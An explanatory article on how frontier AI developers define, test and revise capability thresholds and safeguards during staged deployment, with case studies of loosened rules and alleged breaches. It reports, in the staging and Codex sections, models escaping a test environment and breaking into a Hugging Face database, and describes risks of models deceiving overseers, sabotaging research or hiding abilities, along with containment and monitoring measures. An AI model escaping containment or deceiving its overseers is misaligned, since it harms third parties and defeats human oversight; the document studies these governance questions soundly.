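# Revising agreed capability and safety thresholds during staged AI deployment

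## What is agreed in advance, and with whom

Companies that build the most capable AI models release them in stages, with a review before each step, a practice called staged deployment. A developer trains a model, lets its own staff use it, opens it to a limited group of outside users and then releases it generally. Since 2023 the leading developers have also published safety frameworks, in which they state in advance which abilities in a model will lead them to add protections, delay a release or stop work. An ability described for this purpose is called a capability threshold. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk at that level of ability, such as a filter on dangerous requests or better protection against theft.

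Developers have often revised these thresholds as their models came close to them, by rewriting definitions, altering tests, or keeping both and changing what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Some revisions correct a real mistake, while others release the developer from a promise that has become burdensome. Nobody can tell which kind a revision is without knowing what the developer originally promised, and to whom. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

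### The stages of deployment

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, while the model is being trained or tested, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. The model runs in a sandbox, a computing environment that tightly limits what it can reach. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising the post in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI now keeps its training environments for frontier models off the live internet and can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for their own work. They may give it wider internet access and access to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Containment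 then restricts the model less, so OpenAI relies more on live monitoring and on the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). External deployment adds outside users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

Events in 2026 suggest that internal deployment can be dangerous, and a threshold that applies only when a model is sold does not cover it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that in July, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The article also describes two slower dangers. An employee with access to an unrestricted model could misuse it, and a model that writes the code for its successors could corrupt the research without anyone noticing.

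OpenAI has since argued for moving the checks even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to be that rigorous about AI models.

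OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents for the review before release. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises top management on whether to deploy.

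### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will not take step Z until safeguard Y works. X is the capability threshold, and Z is a move to one of the stages above. Without the commitment to hold back from Z when Y is missing, the threshold would only be a description. Finding out whether the model can do X requires an evaluation, which consists of one or more tests that stand in for the dangerous ability.

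Evaluation causes much of the difficulty with thresholds, because developers can rarely test the dangerous act itself and have to measure proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes a suite of tests run before deployment, with scores fixed in advance that would indicate a possible threshold crossing. Low scores can help rule out a crossing. Because high scores don't prove one, OpenAI adds expert red-teaming (people who deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour) and outside evaluations before making an overall judgment. It treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may bring out more ability later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

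Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), it explains that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It instead asked for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This gave the company more flexibility, but an outsider can read its definition of a dangerous ability without knowing which test result would count as having reached it. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

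OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, is plainer about consequences. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many workloads then stayed paused until staff could move them into environments that met a stricter security standard. The Hugging Face breach also contributed to the pause, so the threshold was not the only cause.

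The table compares the three best-known frameworks. It uses the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, and combines OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

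| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four: non-novel chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical levels; for legal purposes, three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
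| Evaluation | No fixed tests; evidence and argument in a Risk Report every three to six months | Preset scores on proxy tests, then expert testing and overall judgment | Early-warning tests with an alert level below the threshold |
| Safeguard | Named protections for weapons risks; plans and goals for the rest | Whatever sufficiently minimises the risk | Security levels for the model's weights, plus limits on misuse in deployment |
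| Consequence if it is missing | Firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | No deployment at High; safeguards during development at Critical | No general release until a company body accepts the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance bodies |

The Anthropic column reflects a February 2026 rewrite that separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

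### One threshold from definition to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons is the most settled of its four. It covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, both to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy them. The definition leaves "significantly" and "serious" to judgment. A separate threshold for novel weapons covers help to a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

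The matching safeguards are called ASL-3, for the third AI Safety Level. Anthropic published a non-binding plan for them in October 2024, with four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls would match the safeguards to the kind of customer. Classifiers, smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring would then review the conversations. Finally, staff would look for new jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and patch them quickly. The plan also listed many security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without any filters.

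Anthropic switched the protections on as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In its July 2026 policy, it commits to keeping them at least as strong, with classifiers no weaker than the original ones, controls on trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and intelligence on people likely to attempt them. Anthropic may change the particular measures as long as the protection does not weaken.

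To test whether its filters work, Anthropic set itself a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company had only moderate confidence of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic graded this result itself, which affects how much weight outsiders should give it.

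The policy's industry-wide column sets a higher standard. A developer should make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

The policy attaches no automatic halt to this threshold. If a safeguard lapses or changes, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with what it last described or to report the deviation, usually in the next Risk Report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly, and says it would strongly consider a pause even where no rule requires one. If a safeguard is missing, then, Anthropic has to disclose that but can decide for itself whether to pause, which is considerably weaker than the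 conditional form suggests.

### Why commit before the evidence arrives

The most practical reason to write rules for models that do not yet exist is that safeguards take time to build. A developer that waits for proof of danger will have the dangerous model before it has the protection. Anthropic's ASL-3 plan came about seven months before activation. OpenAI found in 2026 that raising the security of its research environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. Anthropic had a similar experience when it postponed the training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. A written date or threshold gives people who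 want this work done an argument for staff and money before the need is obvious. Anthropic calls this a forcing function and counts it as a past success of its policy.

Commercial pressure is another reason to set thresholds in advance. Just before a release, the cost of delay is certain and immediate, while the harm that a delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a six-week postponement as substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Managers who set a threshold two years before a release do not yet know which product it will delay, so they have less reason to choose a convenient one.

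A published threshold also lets outsiders check whether a company's models have crossed it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined confidential Anthropic data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could not have made the second finding without a written threshold. Such checks still depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, although METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves.

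The case against committing early is that developers know least when they first set thresholds. Anthropic has found advance lists of required controls overly rigid. It also admits that its threshold for automated research, meant to catch when AI begins to speed up AI progress dramatically, has been hard to define in measurable terms. An early threshold can therefore bind a developer to the wrong requirement. This is a reason to allow revision, but a developer can also use it to excuse any revision it wants.

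### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and credits METR with first proposing policies of this kind. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the general idea "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, specified protections must be in place. The form appealed to people who disagreed about how soon danger would come. Someone who thought a capability was decades away could accept a burdensome rule about it because they didn't expect the rule to apply for a long time.

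Governments took up this idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to publish frameworks and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed its earlier summit promises and described its framework as "a living document".

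### The parties

In most of these cases it is hard to identify a second party to the agreement, and the nearest candidates are inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when a decision to go ahead rests largely on a marginal risk argument, the claim that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an external review and must approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, management can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

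Under Anthropic's policy, employees can object but have no vote. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous reports of breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

The public receives published versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed changes to the policy since the previous report, including new wording for two thresholds, so a patient reader could track the revisions. Readers can't enforce anything, except by no longer using the company's products or by thinking less of it.

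Outside assessors have contracts. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of firms but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The contracts govern what the assessors can inspect and publish, but give them no say over where a threshold lies.

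Governments come closest to an independent counterparty because they can make promises enforceable. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework because California and the European Union require such a document. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cites among its reasons for admitting assessors, includes a commitment to independent assessment of safety controls. Amodei has gone further, calling for regulators who can block both commercial releases and internal training when they find the risk unacceptable.

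Other developers also have an interest in these commitments. Anthropic promises that if all competitors with similarly advanced models can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay its own work until it does. This is a conditional promise rather than an agreement, because it applies even if no competitor accepts it or makes one in return.

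Hardly any changes to these thresholds need another party's consent, so few are renegotiations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

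## The ways a threshold can change

The number of versions a safety policy has gone through is a poor measure of how much it has changed. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, loosened some requirements, tightened others, and rewrote a few so thoroughly that nobody can say whether they now demand more or less. In February 2026, OpenAI left the text of its framework unchanged but said that a requirement some readers had taken to be unconditional applied only under a further condition. To compare such cases, it helps to ask which part of the threshold changed, whose agreement the developer needed, whether the developer now has to do less, and what it knew about the model when it made the change.

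### Six parts of a threshold that can change

A developer can change the conditional promise behind a threshold in six ways:

- It can reword the threshold, so that the text describes a different ability.
- It can change the test or measure by which it decides whether a model has that ability.
- It can reinterpret the text, keeping the words but applying them differently.
- It can change the safeguard, asking for stronger, weaker or simply different protection.
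- It can change the consequence, so that crossing the threshold leads to a halt, a delay, more testing or nothing.
- It can change the scope, meaning which models the rule covers or which attackers the safeguards have to stop.

A change in a threshold's wording is the easiest kind to notice, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic's policy page links to a marked-up comparison for version 2.2, but not for 2.0 or 2.1.

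Changes to tests are harder to follow because no edit to the framework records them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes how the company kept revising its cyber tests while its definition of "High" cyber ability stayed the same. OpenAI reworked its set of hacking puzzles in July 2025. It also added scenarios to Cyber Range, an exercise in which a model attacks a simulated network, in August and November 2025 and again for this release. The February 2026 edition had fifteen scenarios, four of them new. The previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight of the fifteen, or 53%. It failed all four new ones, so it scored 73% on the eleven older ones. OpenAI sensibly added harder and more realistic exercises, but if a developer makes its tests harder and keeps the same passing score, a model needs more ability to reach the threshold.

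Reinterpreting a threshold takes the fewest approvals. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the text of its policy, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the text means. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### Revision, renegotiation, waiver and breach

In a unilateral revision, the developer replaces a rule for all future cases on its own authority. A renegotiation requires another party's consent. None of the cases below was a renegotiation, because no outside party had the right to refuse.

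California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has not changed this. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company may adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, but may not violate it or lie about it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A developer may therefore comply with the law if it weakens its framework before releasing a model that the old version would have barred, but it breaks its own rules if it releases the model first.

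A waiver excuses one case and leaves the rule in place for later ones. Under a contract, the person who received the promise grants the waiver. A developer that made its promise to the public has nobody to ask, so granting itself a waiver looks much like a breach, a failure to do what the rule in force required.

Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the model fell outside the limit's scope because it was designed for coding, but the limit as Gallagher describes it had no exception for coding models. If so, xAI either waived the rule for one product or broke it, and "broke" seems more accurate because nobody else had agreed to the exception. Gallagher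 writes for the Midas Project, which exists to find such failures, but the dates and the score are easy to check.

A February 2026 dispute over Google's evaluations is less clear. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. It then released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had conducted further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. That would mean Google applied old results to a model they did not cover. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, it is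 still unclear whether such a jump in performance required Google to publish new results.

Breaches can also be small and honestly reported. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the required buffer, a sixfold margin of scale between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. On the same day it revised the policy, extending the deadline to six months and dropping the fixed buffer.

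Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval is believable. It said the three-month schedule had pushed staff to test often when they could have been testing better. But when a company misses a requirement and then removes it, a reader who sees only the current policy won't learn of the breach. Anthropic published the list, which makes this case much easier to judge than the one at xAI.

### Direction and timing

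A revision is looser if it requires less of the developer at the same level of capability, and tighter if it requires more. Some revisions are neither. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, one for fully automating the work of entry-level researchers and another for dramatically accelerating progress. Whether that change was looser or tighter depends on which safeguards applied at each level before and after. A new version often contains more than one kind of change, so it makes more sense to classify individual amendments than whole versions.

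The timing of a revision is evidence about the developer's motive. A developer that revises a threshold before testing the relevant model cannot be fitting the threshold to the results. One that revises it afterwards may have learned something that justifies the change, or may have found that the threshold would block a product. The second explanation is hardest to dismiss just before a release, when the developer has the most to lose from a delay. Even then, the timing doesn't prove that the reason was bad. Outsiders also see only when a company published a change, by which time its staff may have known the test scores for weeks.

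### Anthropic's second policy, October 2024

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would automatically have needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 loosened the policy, mainly by changing the consequence of reaching the threshold, which became a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further evaluation and faster work on safeguards, but would not by itself require the ASL-3 safeguards.

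Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. OpenAI reached a similar view six months later. It moved the same ability from the categories that trigger safeguards to a list for further research, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature. This somewhat supports Anthropic's judgment, although both companies had the same commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

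Critics had predicted changes of this sort. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on their returns. Anthropic's changelog gives their argument some support, because it states the company's new belief about replication without the evidence for it. But in the same version Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research, which a company that only wanted fewer constraints would not have done.

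Version 2.0 also replaced preset tests with an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or, in other cases, raise the alarm too early. The new requirement is stricter because a model can no longer qualify just by not triggering a test. But it is also laxer, since the company that wants to release the model writes the argument and decides whether it succeeds.

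That second point is the critics' main complaint. Steven Adler, whom Gallagher cites, says that AI companies should not grade their own homework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said in remarks Gallagher reports that the company had felt strong pressure to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls as a result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

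A related objection concerns the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped because, it said, the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, argues that any such policy should keep some margin. Tests show the least that a model can do, but a developer needs to know the most it might do, and a buffer allows for the difference. Anthropic kept a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect a model's abilities, but an informal estimate is easier to adjust than a numerical buffer.

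In the same version, Anthropic replaced its lists of specific ASL-3 safeguards with the outcomes they should achieve. It also dropped its promise to protect models at the lower ASL-2 level from distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It reasoned that ASL-2 models had not reached dangerous thresholds, so copying them would do little harm.

### The next level's evaluations, March 2025

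In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels and that the promise therefore added needless complexity. Instead, it committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

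The reason is fair but explains only part of the change, since a company can abandon the idea of levels and still promise to write its next tests early. The old rule required Anthropic to define new tests by a certain point, so that evaluations would be ready before a model needed them. The new rule requires only a review, which Anthropic can complete without defining any new test. Anthropic called the update minor and clarifying on its policy page. The summary there mentions the new commitment to review but not the promise it replaced, though the full changelog records both.

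The amendment does not fit neatly into any of the six categories. It concerned a promise to write tests by a deadline, so it is closest to the test category, but Anthropic had not yet written a test to change. Anthropic made the amendment about two months before it first activated ASL-3, so the deadline for defining the next level's evaluations was approaching.

### Insiders and ASL-3, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote on security in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The ASL-3 standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working for a government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This loosened the standard by narrowing its scope, since the security had to stop fewer kinds of attacker.

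Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. For weapons, it was worried about many people using an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

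The weapons argument has a gap, because one thief who publishes the weights gives everybody an unguarded copy, so there can be more eventual users than possible thieves. Expectations elsewhere were also moving the other way. A month earlier, the April 2025 commentary had called for OpenAI's security to be strong enough that even its staff would find it really hard to download model weights. Anthropic itself treats insiders as a serious threat at higher levels of capability. Its 2026 recommendations for automated research call for controls that would bind even a company's chief executive.

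The timing is harder to defend than the reasoning. Anthropic's explanation doesn't depend on anything discovered that May, so the company could have made the same argument months earlier. If its security already met the older standard, it had no need to amend the footnote that week. If not, the amendment let it avoid a delay or a breach of its own policy. In the changelog, Anthropic explained the threats but didn't say whether its security had met the older standard. A sentence on that would have answered most of the suspicion.

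### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the preset marks on all three of the company's cyber tests, and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High threshold. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without protection against misalignment, one of the safeguards due at that level. Such protection is meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

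OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. In the system card, it said it had recently realised its framework was ambiguous. It said it had intended the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

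The disputed text is one row of a table, with separate columns for the ability, its risk and the safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where they introduce a scenario in which an autonomous model gets past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring and so undermines the company's control of every other risk.

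The critics are right on a literal reading, because High ability triggers everything in the safeguards column. OpenAI's reading also has some support. The column is labeled as safeguards for specific risks, and the only risk in the row that clearly comes from the model itself is the one that depends on autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any category. That entry would add little for cyber if High cyber ability alone were enough to trigger the safeguards, though it would still matter for biology.

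An appendix supports the critics' reading more than OpenAI's. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that misalignment risk is low enough, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Limited autonomy is therefore a way of meeting the requirement, and OpenAI would have to support that claim with evaluations of autonomy. On the company's later reading, the requirement applies only if the model has been found to be autonomous. Both readings can lead to the same release, but on the critics' reading OpenAI must show that the risk is low enough even if the model has not been found to be autonomous.

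That difference mattered because the evidence on autonomy was limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line tasks. Its Safety Advisory Group judged that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. But in the same document, OpenAI described the Cyber Range results as suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI treated doubt about autonomy as a reason to require nothing more, although it had treated doubt about cyber ability as a reason for caution. It did monitor internal use of its Codex models and saw little sign of misalignment. However, the monitoring reviewed actions after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report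 on internal deployment risks.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. Yet the April 2025 commentary, written ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, noted that the safeguards might depend on long-range autonomy and that the text was unclear. The commentary is otherwise severe in its criticism of OpenAI, which makes it more credible on this point. OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity, but left it in place until the day it published the system card. The Midas Project's fallback argument, that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, holds on either reading.

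The case is best classed as a reinterpretation, announced at release, that was looser than the most natural reading of the text. Whether it was also a breach is a legal question. California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating.

OpenAI's condition protected it only briefly. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, Johnston told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

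### The cases classified

All the revisions in this table were decisions by one party.

| Case | Part changed | Type of act | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Consequence | Revision | Looser | Seven months before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic, October 2024: affirmative case replaces preset tests | Test | Revision | Not comparable | After a year of testing |
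| Anthropic, October 2024: longer test interval, no fixed buffer | Test | Revision after self-reported shortfalls | Looser | After the shortfalls |
| Anthropic, October 2024: threshold for AI research added | Wording | Revision | Tighter | Before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic, October 2024: outcomes replace lists of ASL-3 measures | Safeguard | Revision | Not comparable | Before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic, October 2024: distillation promise dropped at ASL-2 | Safeguard | Revision | Looser | While ASL-2 models were in use |
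| Anthropic, March 2025: promise of next-level evaluations dropped | Test (nearest fit) | Revision | Looser | Two months before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI research threshold split in two | Wording | Revision | Not comparable | Two months before ASL-3 began |
| Anthropic, March 2025: threshold for state weapons programmes added | Wording | Revision | Tighter | Two months before ASL-3 began |
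| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded | Scope | Revision | Looser | Eight days before release |
| xAI, August 2025: honesty limit not applied to a coding model | Scope | Self-granted waiver or breach | Looser | At release |
| OpenAI, 2025–2026: new cyber tests | Test | Revision | Not comparable | Between and at releases |
| OpenAI, February 2026: autonomy condition for misalignment safeguards | Interpretation | Reinterpretation; breach alleged | Looser | At release, after test results |
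| Google, February 2026: earlier evaluations applied to Deep Think | Scope | Disputed; possible breach | Looser if the critics are right | At release |

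## When new evidence justifies a revision

Developers usually defend a revision by saying that they have learned something since they wrote the rule. They argue that a threshold stands in for a danger that nobody can measure directly, and that they set it before any model had the relevant ability, when they knew little about how the danger would arise. Later evidence shows them where the threshold is a poor measure of the danger. In their view, keeping the old rule would then mean holding back harmless models or releasing harmful ones, so they should change it.

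A threshold stands in for a danger, but staff also use it to know what to prepare for, and outsiders use it as a fixed text to check a company against. Both uses depend on the wording staying the same, so a slightly inaccurate threshold may be worth keeping. The writers' early ignorance is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they set the threshold too high or too low.

Most disputes are about whether the evidence exposes a fault in the threshold. A threshold can be too strict, so that models reach it before they are dangerous, or too lax, so that dangerous models fall short of it. To show that a threshold is too strict, a developer needs evidence that a model with the ability it describes is safe without the safeguard it requires. The absence of harm so far isn't enough, because the safeguard may have prevented harm, or nobody may have tried to cause any. One serious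 incident can show that a threshold is too lax, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the harm.

The harm from a faulty threshold also depends on the alternatives to revising it. A developer can keep an overly strict threshold for one more release, add the safeguard it requires, and study the question in the meantime. This costs money and perhaps takes some weeks. Keeping a threshold that is too lax could do far more harm. Revising a threshold in response to new evidence is therefore most urgent when the evidence supports tightening it, although Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025 loosened its policy more often than they tightened it.

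### What the evidence is about

New evidence may concern the threshold itself, the tests, the threat or the safeguards. A developer that confuses these may revise the wrong thing.

Evidence about the threshold itself concerns whether the ability it describes comes with the danger. Anthropic made a claim of this kind in 2024 when it decided that early replication abilities did not call for ASL-3 protections. If the claim is right, the developer should reword the threshold or change what crossing it triggers.

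Evidence that a test is flawed doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place. A common flaw is saturation, when models score so near the top of a test that it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by that summer. The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction. In November, METR's update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer in this position needs a better test. Until it has one, it should assume that its models may be more capable than the last reliable result showed.

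Evidence about the threat, meaning who might do harm and what currently stops them, can justify rewording a threshold even if the models have not changed. For example, if a shortage of specialists is the main barrier to a new biological weapon, the threshold should describe a model that can take a specialist's place.

Evidence about safeguards usually does not justify changing the threshold. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not cover a large body of conversations with contractors until April 2026. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and judged the weapons risk to be worse after finding it. The discovery did not change the models' capabilities, so the company needed to repair the failed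 protection rather than redefine what counts as a dangerous model.

### Why honest reviews can still loosen the rules

Even if every revision rests on good evidence, the way developers choose which thresholds to review can bias the overall result. Suppose there are 100 thresholds, of which 50 are too strict and 50 too lax, and nobody knows which are which. Developers review a threshold only when it would stop or delay something they want to do. Models reach the strict thresholds sooner because they are set at lower levels of ability. After a few years, 40 of the strict thresholds and 10 of the lax ones have come up for review.

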